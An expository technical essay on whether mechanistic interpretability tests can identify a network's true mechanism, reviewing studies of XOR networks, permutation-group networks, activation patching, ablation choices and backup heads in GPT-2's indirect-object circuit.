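Testing many networks does not necessarily make up for a lenient detector, because the results may not be independent. A network with a rival mechanism usually passes because it has the features that the detector measures, and other networks with the same rival will have them too. If each network with a rival mechanism had an independent 80 percent chance of passing, ten passes in a row would raise confidence that they all share the template's mechanism from 70 to 93 percent. In the opposite extreme, the detector treats some rivals exactly like the template and always fails the rest. The first pass then rules out the rivals that always fail, which raises confidence to about 73 percent, and the next 999 passes do not raise it further.

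If networks also differ from one another, the lab wants to know what share of them have the mechanism. Suppose 905 of 1,000 networks pass, a rate of 90.5 percent. The margin of sampling error on that rate is about two percentage points, compared with about six for a sample of 100. The lab's estimate of the share with the mechanism still depends on how often rivals pass, again assuming that the detector passes 95 percent of true cases.

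| Rivals that pass | Networks that have the mechanism |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% |

Each row predicts exactly the same pass rate, so training another thousand networks would not help the lab choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulates, from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Better estimates of uncertainty do not remove non-identifiability. More networks can help if the lab varies them in ways that would reveal a rival explanation, which is how Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm.

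### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers rarely know how many rival explanations would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

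In one study, researchers listed every possible circuit in a network, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation counted if they could divide the neuron's activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1 that matched the gate on all the data. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent sets of gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

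They also worked in the other direction, which is closer to a template search. They wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold each intermediate result. To test a candidate, they copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, made the equivalent change in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs agreed. A match was perfect if the outputs agreed for every pair of inputs. Both algorithms had perfect matches, and 159 remained after the team discarded redundant ones. A lab that had thought of only one algorithm would still have found a perfect match for it.

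Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2 percent did in the algorithm search. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

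The counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. For one XOR network, the paper lists all four algorithms that fitted, out of 56 candidates. One computes "A or B, and not both", and another computes "neither both nor none". These two use the same pairs of neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, so few people would call them two mechanisms. Many of the other matches differ only in which of two neurons holds the same value.

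Some disagreements are more substantial. In a circuit from the same network, two first-layer neurons act as NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer can be interpreted as either an OR of those two or a copy of the NAND neuron.

| Network inputs | NAND | NOR | If the next neuron is OR | If it copies NAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
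| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no input produces this | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ only in the last row, which never occurs in normal use. No amount of ordinary data could separate them.

Results from networks this small may not carry over to language models. The team also found 3,209 working circuits in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they could search only its last few layers, which were about as small as the XOR networks.

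### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that we may not need to choose between explanations that predict a network's behaviour equally well, or are equally useful for controlling it. They mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same experimental predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that explanations can't be unique because they depend on the level of detail. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfectly accurate but unhelpful description of itself.

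The reply works for explanations that agree everywhere, but people can usually check agreement only on the cases they have tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. One neuron determines the choice. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" are equally accurate. Only the first suggests that the model is biased about professions. Testing sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would distinguish the two explanations.

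In the XOR case, no input produces the combination that would distinguish the two explanations, so testing them requires an intervention. A researcher could set the NAND neuron to 0 and the NOR neuron to 1 by hand and see whether the next neuron switches on. The result doesn't matter to someone who only runs the network, but it does to someone planning an edit that keeps the NOR neuron on, because that edit would keep the next neuron on under one explanation and not affect it under the other. Researchers have similarly used interventions to test a coset-based explanation of permutation networks.

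Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, want researchers to choose interventions that can distinguish between accounts of what a part does, because the same effect often fits several. In their example from neuroscience, a mouse waits to make a movement, and activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The comparison suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone. Quirke and colleagues' compensating attention heads pose a similar problem for any detector that ablates one part at a time.

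Interventions have limits too. Forcing a network into a state it never reaches on its own may activate pathways that play no part in its normal behaviour. Even causal scrubbing, which swaps every activation for one the hypothesis treats as equivalent, can't distinguish some pairs of hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions as the main remedy when several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour, but concedes that researchers often don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't a general solution either, because many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for accuracy and small size.

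Evidence is mixed on whether competing circuits in language models are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but performed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysts' choices and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two studies changed different things, so they may not conflict, but neither shows whether competing circuits will be interchangeable in a new case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If that holds generally, a lab that studies only high-confidence answers will underestimate how many explanations fit.

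### What should count as a test?

Few researchers now dispute that explanations should be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This standard is stricter than ordinary faithfulness and would rule out many rival explanations, but not all of them, since both of Méloux and colleagues' XOR algorithms passed a test of intermediate steps.

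*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) favours numerical pass marks that researchers fix before the analysis, so that they can't quietly weaken a claim after it fails. This prevents a lab from trying twenty thresholds and reporting only one that passes. But a rival explanation could still meet the same pass mark, so the lab would also need to estimate how often rival explanations pass.

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is consistent with the network's behaviour, but concluding that the circuit is the cause requires further assumptions, for example that the intervention did not activate a dormant parallel pathway. Lin and Liu want papers to state these assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

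Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions or a test that could have falsified its main claim, although three included partial checks. Eight relied at least partly on validation scores to support causal claims. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two people classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles and abstracts, so they could easily have missed one.

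Researchers agree less about what to do when several explanations pass the tests. On a realist view, a network runs one particular algorithm, so researchers should keep testing until they find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more pragmatic view and recommends reporting every explanation that passes. For the copying-head template, the lab would report that the networks depend on a head that copies the largest number, and that either this head or an earlier layer may find that number.

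## Why did three studies explain the same permutation networks differently?

An explanation can pass its tests on every network and still leave out much of how the networks get their answers. This happened with small networks trained to combine permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of items). Three teams trained the same kind of network on this task and published three different explanations. The third team found the features behind the first two explanations in every network it examined, but its own, fuller explanation held for only about half of them.

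### Permutations, cosets and representations

Three cards in a row, A, B and C, can be rearranged in six ways, or permutations, including the one that leaves every card in place. Doing one permutation and then another always gives one of the same six, and the order can change the result. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, whereas swapping the last two places first gives CAB. Mathematicians call a set of operations that can be combined and undone in this way a group. Most of the experiments used S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. S6 contains the 720 permutations of six. The network receives two permutations and has to output their combination, so S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

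A subgroup is a smaller set in which combining any two members gives another member. With the cards, "do nothing" and "swap the first two places" form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same permutation gives a coset. If that permutation swaps the last two places, the results are ACB and BCA, the two arrangements with C in the middle. Cosets formed this way sort the six permutations by where C ends up. If the added permutation comes first instead, the cosets sort them by which card ends up last.

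A representation replaces each permutation with a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that combining permutations becomes multiplying matrices. The sign is a simple representation that assigns 1 to a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number. A larger representation comes from placing the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. An irreducible representation does not split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations. Its "standard" representation works like the triangle, but with five points in four dimensions, all the same distance apart.

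### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input, *a* and *b*, and that its neurons multiply the two to get the matrix for *ab*. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes *c* and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If *c* is correct, the two matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine logits of the Clock.

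Chughtai and colleagues drew their main evidence from one S5 network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The traces for two representations, the sign and the standard, explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its 120 logits. Seven neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard, and two never activated. The researchers also removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for *ab*. This raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than giving every answer an equal chance. Removing the parts that matched *a* or *b* alone did not change the loss.

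The multiplication step was the least certain. In the neurons for the standard representation, the matrix for *ab* explained 11.3 percent of the variance, compared with 39.6 percent for *a* and 37.1 percent for *b*. The ablations show that this small part matters, but they don't show how the neurons compute it.

Chughtai then automated the analysis, and the team ran it on 56 networks, covering seven groups, two architectures and four random seeds. They concluded that every network used their algorithm, although the choice of representations varied from seed to seed. They had expected size to determine which representations a network learned, so they were puzzled that, across 50 S5 networks, the standard representation appeared much more often than the standard multiplied by the sign, although both are four-dimensional.

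### Sorting by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this setup and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Each neuron's summed input, before the ReLU set negative values to zero, took only a handful of distinct values. Permutations in the same coset produced the same value.

One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 5 to place 1. Suppose the permutation applied first moves that item to place *j*, and the second moves whatever is in place *k* to place 1. The item reaches place 1 only if *j* = *k*. The first permutation contributes 2*j* − 6 to the neuron's total and the second contributes 6 − 2*k*, so the total is 2(*j* − *k*), which is zero exactly when the item reaches place 1.

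The neuron also outputs zero when its total is negative, so a zero output doesn't by itself show that the item has gone from place 5 to place 1. The neuron outputs zero for 15 of the 25 combinations of *j* and *k*, and the item reaches place 1 in only five of those. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in the other ten. If either neuron is active, the item has not gone from place 5 to place 1, and the network lowers the logits of answers that would put it there. There are 25 such pairs of places, and together they identify the permutation.

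To see how common this was, Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with every subgroup, 156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6. For each comparison, they summed the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divided the total by the variance over the whole group. A neuron unrelated to the cosets would typically score about the number of cosets, so roughly 2 or more. Over 99.2 percent of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below one in a million.

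They then removed every neuron that scored 1 or more. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. This was a mild test, since fewer than one neuron in a hundred scored that high. In a harsher test, they removed every neuron that scored above 0.00001, which was 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and median accuracy was still 100 percent.

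### How the same evidence fitted both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted an explanation based on cosets equally well. The logits are the clearest example. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. Comparing *ab* with *c* by trace is therefore equivalent to counting the items that both send to the same place, and each of those items corresponds to a coset they share. A wrong answer that agrees with *ab* on two items has a trace of 1 and shares two cosets, while the right answer has a trace of 4 and shares five. A network that only counted shared cosets would produce logits that match the traces without multiplying matrices.

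The weights are ambiguous for a similar reason. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations, so a coset neuron tends to look as if it specialises in a representation. Ablations can't separate the accounts either if the same weights are important in both. Stander and colleagues could find the lookup tables and the multiplied matrices only for the sign.

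Stander and colleagues also had evidence that favoured cosets. The outgoing weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. Neurons tied to different subgroups of the same type often shared a representation, but the average correlation between their outgoing weights was about zero. However, many subgroups involve several representations, and Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron ended up with only one.

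### The same interventions on networks without cosets

Stander and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than correlations, so they predicted how several interventions would affect the network and then tested them. Swapping the learned tables for the two inputs should ruin the network, because the two tables sort permutations into different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of one input should also ruin it, because totals that used to cancel no longer would, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the neuron's usual rule with an absolute value should help, because one neuron could then do what previously took two. Noise that pushes totals up should hurt more than noise that pushes them down, because the method relies on zeros staying at zero. All the predictions came true. Stander and colleagues added that the matrix account gave no reason to expect the absolute value to help.

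In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are zero by itself and the whole group. Neither gives a useful way to sort the numbers, so these networks can't use the coset method.

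| Intervention | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss | S5: accuracy | S5: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the two inputs' tables | 3.85% | 4.15 | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 0.0663 | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse left sign only | 0% | 17.2 | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse right sign only | 0% | 17.2 | 0% | 22.36 |
| Use absolute values | 99.88% | 0.0045 | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
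| Noise, mean 0, spread 0.1 | 99.51% | 0.0752 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise, mean 0, spread 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Noise, mean 1, spread 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Noise, mean −1, spread 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The S5 columns are Stander and colleagues' results. The modulo 53 networks were trained for less time, so they started with a higher loss, but the interventions moved the loss in the same direction in both kinds of network. Wu and colleagues give simpler reasons for some of the results. Swapping the tables does damage even though 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, because training has given each input its own table. The absolute value helps because of how it differs from the usual rule, which turns a total *t* into (*t* + |*t*|)/2. If the *t*/2 parts cancel across neurons, switching to |*t*| doubles the logits, which makes a network that is nearly always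 right more confident.

So the interventions did little to support the coset account, although contrary results could have counted against it. Upward noise cut accuracy to about 50 percent in one case and 88 percent in the other, but Stander and colleagues had predicted only the directions of the effects, and the difference in training makes their sizes hard to compare.

Whether modulo 53 is a fair control depends on how broadly one defines the coset method. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks that add modulo a composite number to use exact cosets. When they found that the networks often learned only one frequency corresponding to an exact coset, they widened the hypothesis to include approximate cosets, which also exist for prime numbers such as 53. On that view, the modulo 53 networks use a related method and should give similar results. But Stander and colleagues' account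 requires values that are constant on the cosets of an actual subgroup. Modulo 53 is a fair control for that claim, and it also shows that these interventions can't distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

### What both accounts had left out

Wu and colleagues' own explanation starts from the fact that a representation's matrices can shuffle a set of points among themselves, as the rotations and reflections of a triangle shuffle its corners. They call such a set a ρ-set, after the Greek letter that stands for a representation. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points, *b* and *b*′. For inputs *x* and *y*, with *y* applied first, its total is

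*b* · ρ(*x*)*a* − *a* · ρ(*y*)*b*′

and its outgoing weight to a candidate answer *z* is

−*b* · ρ(*z*)*b*′

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The vector *a* is a fixed direction that all neurons in the circuit share. The circuit also needs every possible pair of points. The sign, which is one-dimensional, has its own simpler circuit.

The triangle has three corners and therefore nine neurons. If the corners' positions along the direction *a* are 1, 0 and −1, the nine outputs for any two inputs are 2, 1, 1 and six zeros, in an order that depends on the inputs. An active neuron lowers the logit of any answer that would move *b*′ to *b*, and raises the other logits by half as much. A neuron outputs zero whenever the correct answer moves *b*′ to *b*, so no neuron lowers the correct answer's logit, which is (2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. Of the other five answers, two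 get 0.5 and three get −1.

Stander and colleagues' neuron for places 5 and 1 fits this pattern, with the five places at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along the shared direction. They did not explain how to choose the values or how the neurons should fit together. Chughtai and colleagues had identified the representation but not which combinations of its matrix entries each neuron used. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a single input to a single neuron, the ρ-set description is equivalent to the two earlier criteria combined. Most of what they added concerns relations between neurons, such as the shared direction and the complete set of pairs.

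The new account solved the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five points, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs at least ten points and 100 neurons, which is most of the hidden layer. Ranking all of S5's representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues observed. This is good evidence for the account because Wu and colleagues did not collect those results themselves.

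*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for auditing interpretability research with this dispute. It describes the first two accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. Calling them impossible to compare seems too strong, since Stander and colleagues deliberately reproduced the earlier setup. The teams disagreed mainly because each measured a different property of the neurons and then inferred a whole algorithm from it.

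### Turning an explanation into a proof

Since interventions had not separated the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross and others had developed on networks that find the largest of four numbers. The idea is that anyone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee something about its accuracy without trying every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
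2. Find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong one.
3. Find an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could shift that comparison.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible shift. The real network must get all of these right.

For example, if the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and the real network's margin can differ from that by at most 6, the real network must be right. If the margin could differ by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer for that input, though the network may well give one.

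The explanation has to save work compared with testing all 14,400 inputs. In an ideal ρ-set network, every input has the same margin, so one run is enough to find it. The full check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input.

Because the third step measures the distance to the real weights, the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though a wrong explanation can make it useless. Wu and colleagues found that the automated step for grouping neurons was fragile, so they ran it several times on each network and kept the version that gave the best bound. Unlike choosing the threshold with the most matches, this search does not exaggerate the evidence, because every attempt gives a valid guarantee.

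They trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy that rounded to 100 percent. The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0 percent for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the right answers, but always by a smaller margin than their possible difference from the real networks. The ρ-set account guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, and at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks. For most of the rest it guaranteed 0 percent, so hardly any network had a guarantee near the average.

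### The half that did not fit

After these failures, Wu and colleagues looked more closely and found that 45 networks departed from their explanation in one of two ways. In some, the direction *a* varied across neurons. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of points were missing. Wu and colleagues guessed that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7 percent.

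Yet every network they examined met both earlier criteria. Each neuron used only one representation, and its values were nearly constant on cosets. A pipeline that used either or both criteria as its detector would have reported a match in all 100 networks. The match would have been correct about the neurons, but someone who took it as proof of a complete algorithm would have been wrong about nearly half of the networks, even though no test had failed.

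The share of networks that the ρ-set explanation failed to fit also depends on the group. It was 48 percent for S4, the permutations of four items, and 78 percent for A5, the even permutations of five. Missing pairs were much more common in both. Wu and colleagues say they focused on S5 partly because it suits their method. Training may matter as well, because they used a tenth as many passes through the data as the earlier studies and a much weaker penalty on large weights. They noticed no significant difference in the finished networks, but a weaker penalty could plausibly leave more of them with the large weights associated with an inconsistent direction.

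Wu and colleagues warn that a poor bound is not strong evidence that an explanation is wrong. The coset account includes real observations about the neurons that its score of 0 percent does not reflect. To turn the account into a proof, they had to assume the worst case for everything it left unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Someone else might build a better proof from the same account. A tight bound is much more informative, because an explanation that leaves out something important is unlikely to produce one.

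Later theory helps explain why the neuron-level criteria are so easy to meet. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons square their summed inputs. It proves that, for any finite group, in a close approximation to the early stage of training, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where it has one). If something similar happens with ordinary neurons, finding one representation per neuron is weak evidence about how the neurons work together.

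He and colleagues also describe how neurons can work together without a complete set of pairs. In groups where order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, neurons with random phases can jointly favour the right answer because their errors average out. This resembles Wu and colleagues' guess about the networks with missing pairs, but He and colleagues proved it only for groups where order doesn't matter and rely on experiments for permutations. Their use of neurons that square their inputs may also matter. Squaring *p* + *q* produces the term 2*pq*, so their networks multiply almost automatically and may be closer to Chughtai and colleagues' account than the networks in the original dispute are.

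## What does activation patching show, and what can it miss?

Wu and colleagues could check every input because their S5 networks had only 14,400. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so researchers usually test a hypothesis about a model by intervening on a sample of prompts. Their main tool is activation patching, in which they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure the change in output. A clear effect is good evidence that the copied activation matters to whatever differs between the two inputs. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, and a pipeline usually chooses what to patch based on the same hypothesis it is testing.

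### Copying one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Choose a metric, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
2. Run the model on the clean input, the Colosseum prompt, and save its activations. Suppose the metric is 5.
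3. Run it on the altered input, the Louvre prompt. Suppose the metric is −3.
4. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the saved one. Suppose the metric rises to 1.
5. Divide the change by the whole gap between the two inputs to get the normalised effect.

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5

This part restores half of the difference between the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the last two steps for every other part of interest. Normalising makes scores comparable across prompt pairs. It fails when the clean and altered inputs give almost the same metric value, because the divisor is close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for studying circuits, marks such scores as invalid.

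The result applies only to what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so parts that handle only the language or the type of question behave much the same in both runs, and copying their activations changes little. To find the parts that handle language, Heimersheim and Nanda would use an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead.

### Restoring and disrupting

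The steps above restore a clean activation in an altered run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether a part is enough to bring the behaviour back. Researchers can also use noising, which inserts an altered activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on that part. The two tests can give opposite results for the same part.

Suppose parts A and B feed a third part, which adds 4 to the metric when it is on. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the altered run, so the metric falls from 4 to 0. The third part could be an AND gate, which needs both A and B, or an OR gate, which needs only one.

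| Gate | Metric with A restored in the altered run | Effect | Metric with A disrupted in the clean run | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| OR | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0% |

Restoring one part at a time misses both inputs to an AND gate, because the gate needs both of them to turn on. Disrupting one part at a time misses both inputs to an OR gate, because either one is enough to keep it on. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes patching in both directions and combining the results.

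Even using both tests can fail. If a network has two separate routes to the answer and each route needs two parts, restoring any one part has no effect because the other part of its route is still off. Disrupting any one part also has no effect, since the other route still works. A researcher would have to patch the parts in the right combinations, which is hard to do with a template that describes only one route.

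Restoring a late part can also overstate its role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize", because its saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Similarly, restoring the copying head in the invented maximum-finding networks would bring back the right answer even if earlier layers had compared the numbers.

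Path patching can separate these cases. Ordinary patching changes what every later part receives, while path patching changes only what one chosen part receives from another. In the copying-head networks, a lab could alter only the signal from an earlier block of neurons to the head. If the head then copied the wrong number, the earlier block must have been helping to determine which number it copied. Path patching can also show whether a part affects the output directly or only through another part. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a part that passes a signal on from one that only strengthens or weakens it.

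### What should replace the activation?

Ablation is meant to remove a part's contribution by replacing its output, and the result can depend on whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another prompt. The last option, called resampling, is the same as noising if the other prompt is the altered version of the original.

Zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and later parts treat anything below 4 as false. Setting the neuron to zero makes every statement look more false than any real statement does. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with the formula

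λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

where *v* is the replacement value, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a prompt and its partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original value. At λ = 1 nothing changes, at 0 the signal is gone, and at −1 the neuron has its partner's value. For a true statement in this example, *m* is 4 and Δ is −2, so zero gives λ = −4, four times as far from neutral as a complete swap. For a false statement it gives λ = 4, which makes the signal stronger. The average would be about 4, so mean ablation would come close to removing the signal here. Across real prompt pairs, though, the midpoint varies, and a fixed average can overshoot badly where a pair's two values are close together.

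Averages and resampled values also preserve anything that stays the same across prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that this can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its mechanism was known because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. The only useful information one connection carries is each character's position, which is the same for every input. The network needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Whether the connection belongs in the correct circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

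Patching and ablation can therefore disagree about the same part even when both are done correctly. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. The effect of patching depends on how much a part's activation differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its whole activation. If a part outputs 10 on one prompt and 9 on the other, patching changes its output by 1, and zeroing it changes its output by 9 or 10, depending on the prompt.

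### The indirect-object circuit

According to Miller and colleagues, the most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a store and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 percent of such sentences, by an average margin of 3.56.

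Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, taking replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Three late heads, which they called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and these depend on heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the model's preference for the right answer. The full circuit has 26 heads. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's margin.

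The researchers then removed all three name movers to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the rest had behaved in various other ways. A detector that required ablation to halve accuracy, like the one in the copying-head example, would probably have found no name movers in this model.

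To look for other gaps, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, this should affect both equally. It did when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the sets that would produce the largest difference, it found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin, so something outside the circuit was still doing the task. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so a person would have been unlikely to think of testing them.

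A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away, so the less complete explanation scored better on faithfulness. Removing heads at random easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the full model still had backup heads that the smaller circuit lacked.

### Do backup heads really take over?

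Similar compensation appears in other models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation makes up about 70 percent of the loss, which usually leaves enough of an effect to detect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several model families and sizes on ordinary text. The amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the lost head.

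Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent compensation comes from parts that oppose others all the time, rather than from a reaction to damage. Ablation just removes what those parts were opposing. For example, suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's margin, and a later part always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. Together they contribute 2. Removing the head lowers the margin by only 2, because the later part now has nothing to subtract. A researcher who expected a drop of 3 would conclude that something had compensated for the other 1, even though the later part is following the same rule as before.

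To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict in steps, rather than deleting those neurons. The response of a part that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump, while the response of a part with a fixed rule should change in a straight line. They found approximately straight lines. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the signal. The lines also predicted the responses at intermediate steps that the team had kept out of the fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

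This is fairly strong evidence for those parts, but the team tested the four larger models on only one task and chose the parts by looking for weights related to words such as "true" and "false". If the account holds more widely, researchers should be able to see some compensating parts in an undamaged network, provided they look for opposition as well as support. A template that lists only helpful parts would leave them out.

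### How a template narrows the test

A lab that already has an explanation tends to design its patching experiments around it, including the prompts, the metric and the parts of the model to test. Each of these choices can hide a rival mechanism.

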